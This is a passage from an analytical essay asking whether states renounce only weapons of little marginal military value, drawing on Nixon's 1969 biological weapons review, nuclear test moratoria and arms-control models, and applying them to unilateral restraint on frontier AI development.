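# Do states give up only the weapons they can spare? Low military value, unilateral renunciation and the case of AI

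## The argument and the cases it rests on

Unilateral renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon, or an activity such as testing one, whether or not its rivals do the same. It is uncommon because a state that disarms alone leaves its rivals armed. A common explanation for the cases that did occur is that the weapon added little to what the state already had, so the state lost almost nothing by giving it up.

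Scholars of arms control look to the history of weapons for guidance on whether states might hold back on artificial intelligence (AI). A single state could, for example, slow its work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If states give up only the weapons they can spare, and no major power believes it can spare AI, that history may give little reason to hope for such restraint.

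### Three American cases

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he limited future American biological weapons work to defensive research and said he hoped other nations would follow.

On 13 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, and destroy its whole stockpile. *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) tied the timing of both promises to the entry into force of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban then under negotiation in Geneva. By January 1993 the convention was complete and open for signature (Bush, 1993, *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

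The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Less than two weeks later, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended testing for nine months, and President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993. Jill Hruby (2022), then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider nuclear explosive test* that few people had expected the halt to last.

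### Treaties, non-use and moratoria

Renunciation differs from a treaty, in which each state accepts limits on condition that the others do too. Bush's earlier offer on chemical weapons, in 1989, was a proposal for that kind of exchange. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, he proposed to eliminate more than 80% of the American stockpile if the Soviet Union cut its own to an equal level and the two sides agreed on inspections.

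The 1991 statement is harder to classify because the chemical case is part renunciation and part treaty. Bush committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its chemical stocks, and The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that he had dropped his demand to keep a small reserve for retaliation. A 1991 Heritage Foundation paper, *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, described the decision as unilateral. But the ten-year period for destroying the stocks would start only when the treaty entered into force.

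A state can also keep a weapon but refrain from using it in war, as Germany and Britain did with poison gas in the Second World War. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, attributes their restraint to fear of retaliation. In an excerpt from his book *Army of None* (2018), part of AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, he notes that Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none. Nixon's 1969 announcement included both kinds of restraint. He gave up biological weapons altogether, but on lethal chemical weapons he only reaffirmed that the United States would never use them first, which left it free to keep a stockpile and retaliate in kind.

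A moratorium is a declared halt that the state can end when it chooses. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared one on nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended it through 1986, until pressure from the Soviet military made him allow testing again. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in the 1993 American policy debate, recounts this history in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (*Arms Control Today*, 2019). He also quotes President Clinton's warning that he would prepare to resume testing if another nation broke the halt.

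A 1996 treaty would make the halt a permanent legal ban, but thirty years later it had yet to take effect (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The halt therefore still depends on each government's choice. In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and Lewis and Stein observed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that later statements by senior officials did not clear this up. By September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant was describing the voluntary moratorium as in doubt and blaming the Trump administration's approach (*Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026).

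### The argument in premises

The argument that these cases carry no lesson for AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Unilateral renunciations cluster among weapons of low marginal military value.
2. The low value of those weapons is the reason why states gave them up.
3. Frontier AI has high value, both military and economic.
4. Therefore the past renunciations are not precedents for restraint on AI.

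A weapon's marginal military value is what it adds to a state's security given everything else the state keeps. This can be far less than what the weapon could do alone. A germ weapon that could kill a city's population may add little to the security of a state with nuclear weapons, if nuclear weapons can substitute for it.

The claim about clustering describes a pattern, which a historian could check by listing renunciations and judging what each weapon was worth to its owner at the time. The claim about reasons is harder to establish, because a state may have given up a weapon of little value for some other reason: to save money, win standing abroad, lower the risk of accidents, slow the weapon's spread or encourage rivals to follow. A state weighs these gains against the loss of the weapon. The argument as it stands leaves them out for AI too. A state loses more through restraint when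 a technology is valuable, but whether it would accept that loss also depends on what it expects to get in return.

### A prediction and a warning

People who say that the precedents "do not apply" may be predicting that states will not hold back on AI, because it is too valuable to them. Or they may be warning that although past renunciations required states to sacrifice little, this does not show that restraint on AI would too.

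The warning needs much less support, because it doesn't depend on why Nixon acted. Suppose an advocate of slowing AI points out that the United States gave up biological weapons and suffered no visible loss. If those weapons had little marginal value, we would expect the loss to be small, and that doesn't show how much a state would lose by giving up something valuable.

The prediction depends on a strong form of the claim about reasons. Low value would have to be close to a necessary condition for renunciation, so that no likely gain could make up for the loss of a valuable weapon. A single clear case of a state giving up something it badly wanted would damage the prediction. It would not weaken the warning, and it would be the best evidence available on how much states lose when restraint requires a large sacrifice. The warning also leaves open whether a state ought to slow AI, since a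 large sacrifice can be justified if the danger is great enough.

### Who makes the argument

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) give the most developed version of the argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They explain the success or failure of arms control by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived "horribleness". A weapon has high military value if it is effective, gives unique access to targets or provides a decisive advantage in battle. It counts as horrible if people see it as inhumane, indiscriminate, destabilising or disruptive to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on one another, and how many of them have to take part.

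Lamberth and Scharre illustrate their argument mainly by contrasting nuclear and chemical weapons. Nearly all states have turned against chemical weapons, which only pariah states occasionally use, while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. Yet nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, so states would have abolished them first if horribleness decided the matter. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often "for weapons that are not especially valuable".

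The contrast is suggestive, but it involves only two weapons, and they differ in more than their military value. Lamberth and Scharre mention another possible cause, the ancient prohibitions on poison, which helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a longer paper by the same pair (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), traces the idea to the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts listed six factors that decide whether states can regulate a weapon, and Crootof listed eight. Effectiveness is arguably the most important factor on both lists. Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most, but they call the idea that states can never ban a militarily useful weapon "oversimplified". Their counterexample is gas. The mere threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks and protective suits, which make it harder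 to see, breathe and shoot. Most states have nevertheless controlled its use, because the added suffering and the fear of retaliation in kind outweighed the advantage.

Their conclusion about AI is also milder than the prediction. They compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all military uses of AI would be about as workable as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". But they expect that states could agree to limit particular uses, and they note that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them.

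Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, states the prediction more bluntly in an essay in the November 2025 issue of *Strategika*, a Hoover Institution periodical. She grants that the law has had some success with expanding bullets and chemical weapons, but writes that many other technologies have resisted regulation because they were "mission-critical", and that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She presents this as a general lesson of history and lists no cases in support, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons in Lamberth and Scharre. She still ends the essay by calling for the law to act before a catastrophe involving AI weapons.

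The most explicit ranking is the work of Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that he revised in November 2026, compares chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons and AI on eight dimensions. Four of them bear most directly on the argument:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
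| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Substitutes | Yes, conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Cost to reputation | High, because of a taboo | Mixed: stigma and prestige | Low: leadership brings prestige |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, no regime for biological | Possible through observable materials | Difficult for software, partly possible for large-scale computing |

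The entries are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, as he says, and are not based on measurement. On value, he argues that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and often less effective than conventional arms, while nuclear weapons matter greatly for deterrence but have little economic use. With AI, military and economic motives reinforce each other. Commercial competition would still drive development if governments settled their military rivalry, and military rivalry would still drive it if companies agreed to slow down. He adds that restricting military AI would mean restricting economic AI, which would greatly reduce a nation's productivity. This comes close to the warning about cost.

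A paper on early nuclear diplomacy, which AI Safety Fundamentals also excerpts, gives a further reason to rank the value of AI above that of nuclear weapons. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more nuclear strength adds little, whereas the value of AI has no obvious plateau.

That plateau shows a gap in Dasdan's comparison. He rates nuclear weapons as a class but does not rate nuclear test explosions, and in 1992 the United States gave up the tests while keeping the weapons. The relevant value is how much another test would have added to an arsenal that more than a thousand tests had already produced. That addition can be small even when the arsenal itself is of the highest value. Similarly, a state that slowed its development of frontier AI models would keep the ones it had.

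### What changes when one state acts alone

Most of this literature is about agreements. Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as "agreements that states make", and Dasdan writes about coordination among many actors. Acting alone is easier for a state in some ways and harder in others.

Unilateral renunciation is easier because a government does not have to negotiate a definition of AI, inspect a rival's computers or bring a dozen governments into talks. Two of the four legal obstacles that Trabucco lists, the lack of an agreed definition and the difficulty of verification, mainly hinder a common rule. A single government can choose its own definition and knows whether it is keeping to it.

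Scharre and Lamberth describe the desire for arms control as a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to restrain its adversaries' use of it. An agreement restrains the adversary in return for the state's own restraint, which is how the United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on missiles they valued highly. A state that renounces a weapon alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same and can only hope they will, as Nixon did. Low marginal value should therefore matter more for unilateral renunciations than for treaties, unless renouncing the weapon brings some benefit that doesn't depend on other states. Germany gained such a benefit when it withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War. Reports had spread that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they caught with the weapon, so the withdrawal protected Germany's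 own men.

Lamberth and Scharre also quote the political scientist James Morrow's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare." Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. His finding concerns armies at war, so it is weaker evidence about a government that reviews its arsenal in peacetime, when it has time to change course.

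Whether a state can benefit from restraining itself depends on how the others would respond. Dasdan argues that pressing ahead with AI is plausibly the better choice whatever rivals do, because it wins a decisive lead if they hold back and avoids defeat if they do not. If he is right, a state that slows down alone loses. But he does not claim to have proved it, and he cites Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who regard a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the others to do the same. Then a visible first step might be worth taking, because it gives rivals some reason for confidence. The United States responded differently to Gorbachev's two moratoriums on nuclear testing. The Reagan administration did not reciprocate the first, in 1985, but according to von Hippel, the second, in October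 1991, and its extension by Boris Yeltsin prompted members of the US Congress to introduce the bill that led to the American halt.

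## When giving up a weapon pays, and how that shapes the record

Before giving up a weapon unilaterally, a government weighs the likely response of rivals, the money it would save, the accidents it would avoid and the security it would lose. Under a simple decision rule that combines these factors, a state gives up a weapon when the weapon's marginal value, *m*, is smaller than the gains from giving it up, *b*.

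### The two sides of the decision

Marginal value is the difference between two levels of security:

*m* = (security with the full arsenal) − (security with the same arsenal minus that one weapon)

For an activity such as testing, *m* is what further tests would add.

*b* is everything the state expects to gain by renouncing the weapon, including any restraint by rivals. Accident risk could go on either side of the comparison, since a dangerous weapon also makes its owner less secure. It goes in *b* here to avoid counting it twice.

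Some of these gains are military. The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, as saying that nearly every aim of arms control is also an aim of "our unilateral military plans and policies". On that view, a government may improve its own defence by scrapping a weapon likely to make a crisis more dangerous. Other gains depend on how other countries react. According to the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*, states follow the laws of war partly because they expect doing so to help their reputation, bring strategic benefits or lead others to show similar restraint.

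Both *m* and *b* are expectations. A government acts on what it believes a weapon is worth, and it can be wrong. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nobody knew the military advantages and drawbacks of poison gas before the First World War, and add that states unsure about a new weapon may prefer to keep the option of using it. Uncertainty can therefore raise *m*, because a weapon with no clear use today might turn out to be valuable. This makes early bans harder, whereas Lamberth and Scharre also observe that weapons are easier to ban before armed forces rely on them.

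### Total value and marginal value

A weapon's total value can differ greatly from its marginal value. Suppose a state wants to deter a rival from attacking. In this invented example, it would succeed with probability 0.60 with biological weapons alone, 0.95 with nuclear weapons alone, and 0.96 with both.

The biological arsenal alone would deter the attack with probability 0.60. But the state already has nuclear weapons, which alone would deter it with probability 0.95, and having both arsenals raises this only to 0.96. The biological arsenal therefore adds 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, while the nuclear arsenal adds 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. These marginal values add up to 0.37, far less than 0.96, because each arsenal would deter most of what the other deters.

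A weapon's marginal value therefore depends on what other weapons the state has. A state without nuclear weapons, whether it never had them or had already scrapped them, would lose the full 0.60 if it gave up the same biological arsenal. "Low military value" describes a weapon's place in one state's arsenal at one time, so we learn little about what a weapon is worth to a weaker state when a well-armed one renounces it.

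To compare *m* with *b*, we need to put both in the same unit. Suppose the government values preventing the attack at 100 units. The biological arsenal is then worth 1 unit and the nuclear arsenal 36. If the gains from renouncing biological weapons come to 3 units, the state should give them up. But if the attack would be ten times as bad, the same 0.01 change in probability is worth 10 units, and the state should keep them.

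### The selection effect

Suppose a state has ten weapons, with marginal values of 1 through 10, and the gains from giving up any one of them are 3. For simplicity, assume that giving up one weapon doesn't change the value of the rest. Under the rule, the state gives up only the weapons worth 1 and 2.

A historian who studies these two renunciations will correctly find that the state lost an average of 1.5 per weapon. But the average value of all ten weapons is 5.5, and the eight that the state kept average 6.5. If someone uses the historian's figure to estimate how much the state would lose by giving up the weapon worth 9, the estimate will be too low by 7.5.

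This is a selection effect, because the factor whose effect we want to know also determines which cases we can observe. More cases would not remove it. If a hundred states had the same ten weapons and the same gains, the historical record would contain two hundred renunciations, each involving a military loss of 1 or 2.

Selection also distorts what we learn about rivals. Suppose that when a state gives up a weapon, a rival can gain an advantage equal to *m* by building that weapon itself, which uses resources worth 3. In the two cases on record, *m* is at most 2, so no rival would build the weapon. The historian might conclude that rivals don't exploit unilateral restraint. But if a state gave up the weapon worth 9, a rival would build it for a net gain of 6.

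Political scientists have studied the same problem in treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states usually kept their agreements although nobody did much to enforce them, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that most treaties require states to change only modestly what they would have done anyway. Good compliance with such treaties therefore does not show that states would comply with more demanding ones.

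They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may simply have chosen easier pieces, Haydn rather than Mahler. To judge the cuts, she would have to consider how difficult the music was.

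The equivalent of difficulty for a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each state knows that cheating will bring two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because cheating becomes more profitable, and beyond a cut of about 37%, even permanent retaliation is not enough to deter it.

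A state that gives up a weapon unilaterally faces no agreed retaliation if it changes its mind. Unilateral renunciations should therefore last mainly where the state has little wish to reverse them, which is another reason to expect those that last to include weapons of low marginal value.

### What larger gains change

Under the rule in the ten-weapon example, a state gives up even a valuable weapon if the gains exceed the weapon's value. The state keeps its most valuable weapons in that example because the gains are only 3. Suppose the gains from giving up the weapon worth 9 rise to 9.5, perhaps because allies offer a large payment or because rivals are now likely to follow. The state would then give it up, because it would lose 9 units of security but still be 0.5 better off overall.

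If the gains change for all ten weapons, the number of renunciations changes with them, and so does their average cost:

| Gains *b* | Weapons given up | Average *m* of those given up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| 9.5 | 9 of 10 | 5.0 |

If the gains from giving up a weapon have usually been small, we would expect states to have given up mostly weapons of little military value. That record doesn't show that they would refuse to give up a more valuable weapon for larger gains. Predicting that states will not hold back on AI therefore requires estimates of both the gains from restraint (*b*) and AI's military value (*m*), while warning about the military value they would lose through restraint requires only *m*.

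So selection distorts historical estimates of how much states lose through restraint and how far rivals exploit it. It doesn't affect the decision rule, which can predict both the weapons that states give up and the ones they keep. Cases in which *b* changed for reasons unrelated to *m* also remain informative. Suppose two states have the same weapon and similar enemies, but only one is offered aid for disarming, because an election abroad has brought a generous government to power. If that state disarms and the other does not, we learn something about the effect of *b*.

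Such cases are hard to find because *m* and *b* often change together. A scientific report that a weapon is unreliable lowers *m*. If the report adds that the weapon endangers its owner's troops, it also raises *b*, and either change could explain a renunciation that follows. A researcher also has to include weapons that states kept, because renunciations alone cannot show how the two groups differ.

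### The risk of circularity

The rule explains nothing if our only evidence for a weapon's low value is that the state gave it up. A historian who reasons this way will conclude that every renounced weapon was useless and every weapon a state kept was valuable, whatever the facts. The same problem can arise with *b*, because if a state gives up a plainly valuable weapon, one can always say that the gains must have been larger still. To test the rule, we need evidence from before the decision about both the weapon's value and the gains from giving it up.

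Officials' later statements are weaker evidence, because leaders have motives to understate or overstate the value of a weapon they have just scrapped. They may call it useless to answer critics who say the country is now weaker, or make the sacrifice look large to persuade other states to follow.

Five earlier measures can help, though each has a weakness:

| Measure | Sign of low marginal value | How it can mislead |
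|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Spending falls before anyone proposes renunciation | A cheap weapon can be valuable, and local jobs can keep a useless one funded |
| Doctrine | War plans give the weapon no task that others could not do | Plans can lag behind technology |
| The military's own advice | Commanders do not object to losing the weapon | Armed services tend to defend their own programmes |
| Use in war | Armies that used the weapon gained little from it | Fear of retaliation can keep a valuable weapon out of use |
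| Rivals' investment | Rivals with similar arsenals spend little on it | A rival with a weaker arsenal may need the weapon more |

Several of these signs together are more convincing than any one alone, particularly if they come from people with different interests. Spending is usually better evidence than speeches. Lamberth and Scharre warn that much of the rhetoric about military AI may not match what armed forces are investing in it. The American government's review before Nixon's 1969 announcement on biological weapons is one source of such evidence.

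*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses officials' private assessments from the time to study arms control agreements. In 1932, for example, the British Admiralty opposed international inspections of armaments because inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had run down. The same method also suits the study of renunciations.

Another of their examples shows why a military's advice should be treated with caution. During talks on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet armed forces resisted inspections. Memoirs and Politburo papers indicate that Soviet political leaders came to think the armed forces were trying to hide waste and incompetence more than to protect Soviet military power. Likewise, the Soviet military's pressure on Gorbachev to resume nuclear tests shows that it wanted the tests, but not how much they added to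 Soviet security.

### How rare restraint is in war

Lamberth and Scharre quote the conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare", which comes from Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). Morrow explains in detail how he studied the 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in later draft chapters of *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009).

Morrow and his assistants listed every pair of states that fought each other and rated how each treated the other, with separate ratings for nine areas of the laws of war, including the treatment of prisoners, the bombing of cities and the use of chemical and biological weapons. The ratings reflected how serious and frequent the violations were, and Morrow grouped them into four levels. Of the 947 cases that the researchers could rate from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance and 21% low compliance, while in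 6% the state ignored the rules.

Restraint itself was therefore common, but Morrow rarely found one side showing it while the other repeatedly committed serious violations. In over 90% of 1,066 observations, the two sides were no more than one level apart. Among the pairs that were furthest apart, some of the better-behaved states had little ability to retaliate. North Korea, for example, could not answer the bombing of its cities in the Korean War. A state decided not to respond in kind in only seven cases, all about the treatment of wounded soldiers.

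Morrow's explanation for restraint has the same form as the decision rule. In his model, a state considers how much a violation would raise its chance of winning a battle (Δ*p*), how much better winning that battle is than losing it (*V*), and the harm it would suffer as a result of the violation (*c*). The state holds back when Δ*p* × *V* is less than *c*. Suppose a gas attack would raise the chance of victory by 0.05 and bring the state 3 units of harm. If winning the battle is worth 40 units, the attack gains 2 and the state refrains. If the battle could decide the war and is worth 80, the attack gains 4 and the state goes ahead. A weapon's value can therefore change during a war. The model also implies that a state that would gain from a violation at the outset has no reason to wait, and Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations did tend to come early.

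Chemical and biological weapons had the best record of the nine subjects, and the treatment of civilians had the worst. Morrow's explanation is that any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. A government can therefore enforce its own ban on gas, and its enemy can be fairly sure that a gas attack was deliberate. The difference could also fit the view that states give up only what they can spare. Morrow tested the effects of the subject of the rule, the type of government, the balance of power, the intensity of the war and whether states had ratified the relevant treaty, but he did not measure how much each weapon was worth to its owner. His results therefore cannot show whether ease of control or low military value matters more.

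The ratings for gas and germ weapons also don't show whether a state gave anything up by complying. Morrow assumed that every state at war could have made such weapons, and counted a state as complying fully if the specialist literature reported no use. A state that badly wanted to use gas but held back therefore gets the same rating as one that had no interest in it.

He did find one kind of restraint that depended less on the enemy. Democracies that had ratified a treaty tended to follow it better than democracies that had not, and they were less ready to retaliate when the other side had not ratified. Ratification had little of this effect on other governments. But *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), which studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians.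 A state's signature is therefore weak evidence that it will hold back when it sees an advantage in breaking the rules.

The rarity Morrow reports is not an estimate of how often states renounce weapons, because he did not rate whether states built, tested or destroyed them. If a state had scrapped its gas before a war and its enemy also used none, his data would record that both complied but not that one had acted alone. He acknowledges that when both sides comply, the data cannot show whether they feared retaliation or restrained themselves.

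The finding is more useful for predicting how long a renunciation is likely to last. If states seldom keep holding back after an enemy breaks a rule, we should expect many peacetime renunciations to end when a rival exploits them. This is consistent with Clinton's warning in 1993 that he would prepare to resume nuclear testing if another nation broke the halt.

### Why agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although an agreement could leave both sides equally secure at a lower cost. They argue that agreements need monitoring, and that monitoring reveals too much. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. States reach no agreement when any inspection thorough enough to assure the other side of compliance could also tempt it to use what it has learned.

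In one model of two states, one can secretly try to build new arms. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the state's position improves by *G*. This gain comes later, so it is multiplied by a discount factor *δ*, slightly below 1. The state is tempted to arm when *δλG* is greater than *k*.

Some invented numbers show how this relates to the decision rule. Let *k* be 1, *λ* 0.2 and *δ* 0.95. If success would improve the state's position by 10, the expected gain is 1.9, which is more than the cost, and the state wants to arm. If success would add only 4, the expected gain is 0.76, and the state will not arm even without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman exclude this second case, in which a state holds back alone because the weapon adds too little: "We discard this uninteresting case." We therefore cannot use their model to estimate how common this kind of restraint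 is. Their explanation for why agreements are rare doesn't apply to it either, because a state needs no inspectors to know whether it is arming.

The model helps explain why valuable weapons are scarce in the wider record of restraint. When *m* is below *b*, a state can give up the weapon alone. When *m* is higher, it will usually want something in return, such as a matching limit on its rival, and each side must then be able to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman find that monitoring problems hampered arms control between the two world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

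Some of the agreements that succeeded limited valuable weapons, especially where states could watch one another without inspections. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited their battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, because states could quickly put conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to use in a war. The battleship limits held back naval spending for over a decade. They are evidence that states will accept limits on weapons they value if their rivals do the same, but not that a state would accept such limits alone.

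Monitoring can still matter to a state that disarms alone, because some of the gains in *b*, such as calmer rivals and an end to sanctions, depend on others believing that the weapons are gone. Iraq had this problem after the Gulf War of 1991. Its disarmament was not truly unilateral, because it acted under international pressure, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. By 1996 it had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections, fearing that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003, so Iraq gained neither the security nor the relief from sanctions that disarming might have brought.

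## Biological weapons beside a nuclear deterrent

Nixon renounced biological weapons after a six-month review of what they were worth to the United States. The review's papers and minutes were secret then, but most are now public. They show what officials believed before he decided, so we can use them to judge whether he gave the weapons up because they added little.

### The review and its central question

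Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for the review in the spring of 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended it to the president. The order that followed, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), covered both chemical and biological weapons. Ronald Spiers of the State Department led officials from State, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies in preparing the options.

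The Pentagon was late with its contribution. According to the State Department's guide to the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird wanted the views of every interested part of his department, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The Pentagon then produced two contradictory papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a full biological capability, while Laird's civilian staff saw no need for one.

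The president's science advisers also doubted the weapons' value. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and their effects are unreliable. They have a short shelf life, so an army would have to keep replacing its stock. The weapons would be redundant in a nuclear exchange.

The review's central question was whether biological weapons added anything significant to the nuclear arsenal. Kissinger put it to a committee of senior officials on 30 October, and the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records their discussion. Spiers could imagine the United States using germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought it would then be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why it would need the germs in that case. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, replied that it would depend on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe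 as an example. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe.

Vannoy argued more convincingly that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. On this view, the marginal value of biological weapons was low only while the nuclear arsenal stayed large.

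The weakest argument for keeping biological weapons was that they could be used to retaliate. Kissinger pointed out that the United States would need time to detect an attack and deliver a counterattack, and would then have to wait for the disease to develop. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought the armed forces would choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances.

The Joint Chiefs could name one task that some biological agents did better than any other American weapon, which was to make people ill, usually without killing them. Vannoy described an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days that lasted a week or more, so that troops could capture an island from a sick garrison. The United States had no effective chemical equivalent. But McRae said there was little data on how well the method would work even on an island, and Vannoy accepted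 that some people would die, possibly including children and the elderly.

### How the Joint Chiefs gave way

The working group's final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), is dated 10 November. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints its arguments and the summary that Kissinger gave the president. Nixon had four options:

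1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons.
2. Keep only the incapacitating ones.
3. Keep only research, for both attack and defence.
4. Keep only research for defence, with enough offensive work to guard against surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth.

The National Security Council met on 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and admitting that the government knew little about it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the stockpile. It cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and its main value was to deter others from using such weapons. The plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reactivating it would take two to three years. Nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, and the Joint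 Chiefs thought it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond.

Wheeler also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and that nuclear force risked escalation. He may have meant that a biological arsenal offered another way to respond. But he had just told the council that the American stockpile came to pounds rather than tons, hardly enough for a serious reply.

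Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, objected that a disease might take two weeks to appear and a counterattack another two weeks. Wheeler then gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said, and asked only for a small defensive research programme. Laird said that biological weapons, unlike chemical weapons, had no deterrent quality. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, concluded that there was not much disagreement.

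Wheeler's concession is better evidence than Laird's agreement, because armed services tend to defend whatever they have. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger on the subject, joked decades later that the Joint Chiefs would have opposed a ban on fly swatters as a bad precedent. The Joint Chiefs defended chemical weapons at the same meeting and did not yield. Because they were the defenders of both programmes, the difference suggests that they thought the biological one was worth less.

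Officials' later statements are less reliable. On 9 December, two weeks after Nixon's announcement, Laird wrote to colleagues that the United States did "not have a biological warfare capability", although Wheeler had told him in November that a plant could begin production within a month.

The early evidence therefore suggests that the weapons' marginal value was low. It also shows that saving money was not an important reason for the decision, because the weapons cost so little to keep. A government that follows the decision rule keeps a cheap weapon of slight value unless it gains something else by giving it up.

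### Weapons that could still kill a city

This does not mean that biological weapons were ineffective. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, American policy from 1956 was to be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make the armed forces more effective. Nixon ended the programme when 25 years of work had only just come to fruition, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

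Much of that work consisted of secret field trials. Researchers released simulants, bacteria they believed harmless, and measured how far the cloud travelled and how much of it people would breathe in. In September 1950 a navy ship sprayed bacteria off San Francisco, and the testers concluded that an attack from the sea could spread effective doses over a large area. In June 1966 army researchers dropped light bulbs full of bacteria in the New York subway, where the trains pulled the cloud through the tunnels. With a real pathogen, such releases could have caused mass casualties. The army disclosed these trials to Congress in 1977.

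The San Francisco and New York trials used simulants, which show where particles go but not how many people would fall ill. The trials are therefore good evidence about spreading an agent and weaker evidence about deaths. Officials in 1969 nevertheless took the threat to cities seriously. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency told Kissinger's committee that experiments in the United States indicated that biological weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Vannoy said the weapons would be highly effective against civilians.

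Biological weapons could seem militarily poor and still be frightening as a threat to cities, because the delay that makes them unsuitable for battle or quick retaliation matters much less in an attack on a city. The delay may even help an attacker who wants to hide. Loomis thought the best use of biological weapons would be clandestine.

Biological weapons had a high total value but a low marginal value for the United States, because it could already destroy any city with nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons had no substitute. When Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone in the room agreed that they could.

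### The equaliser argument

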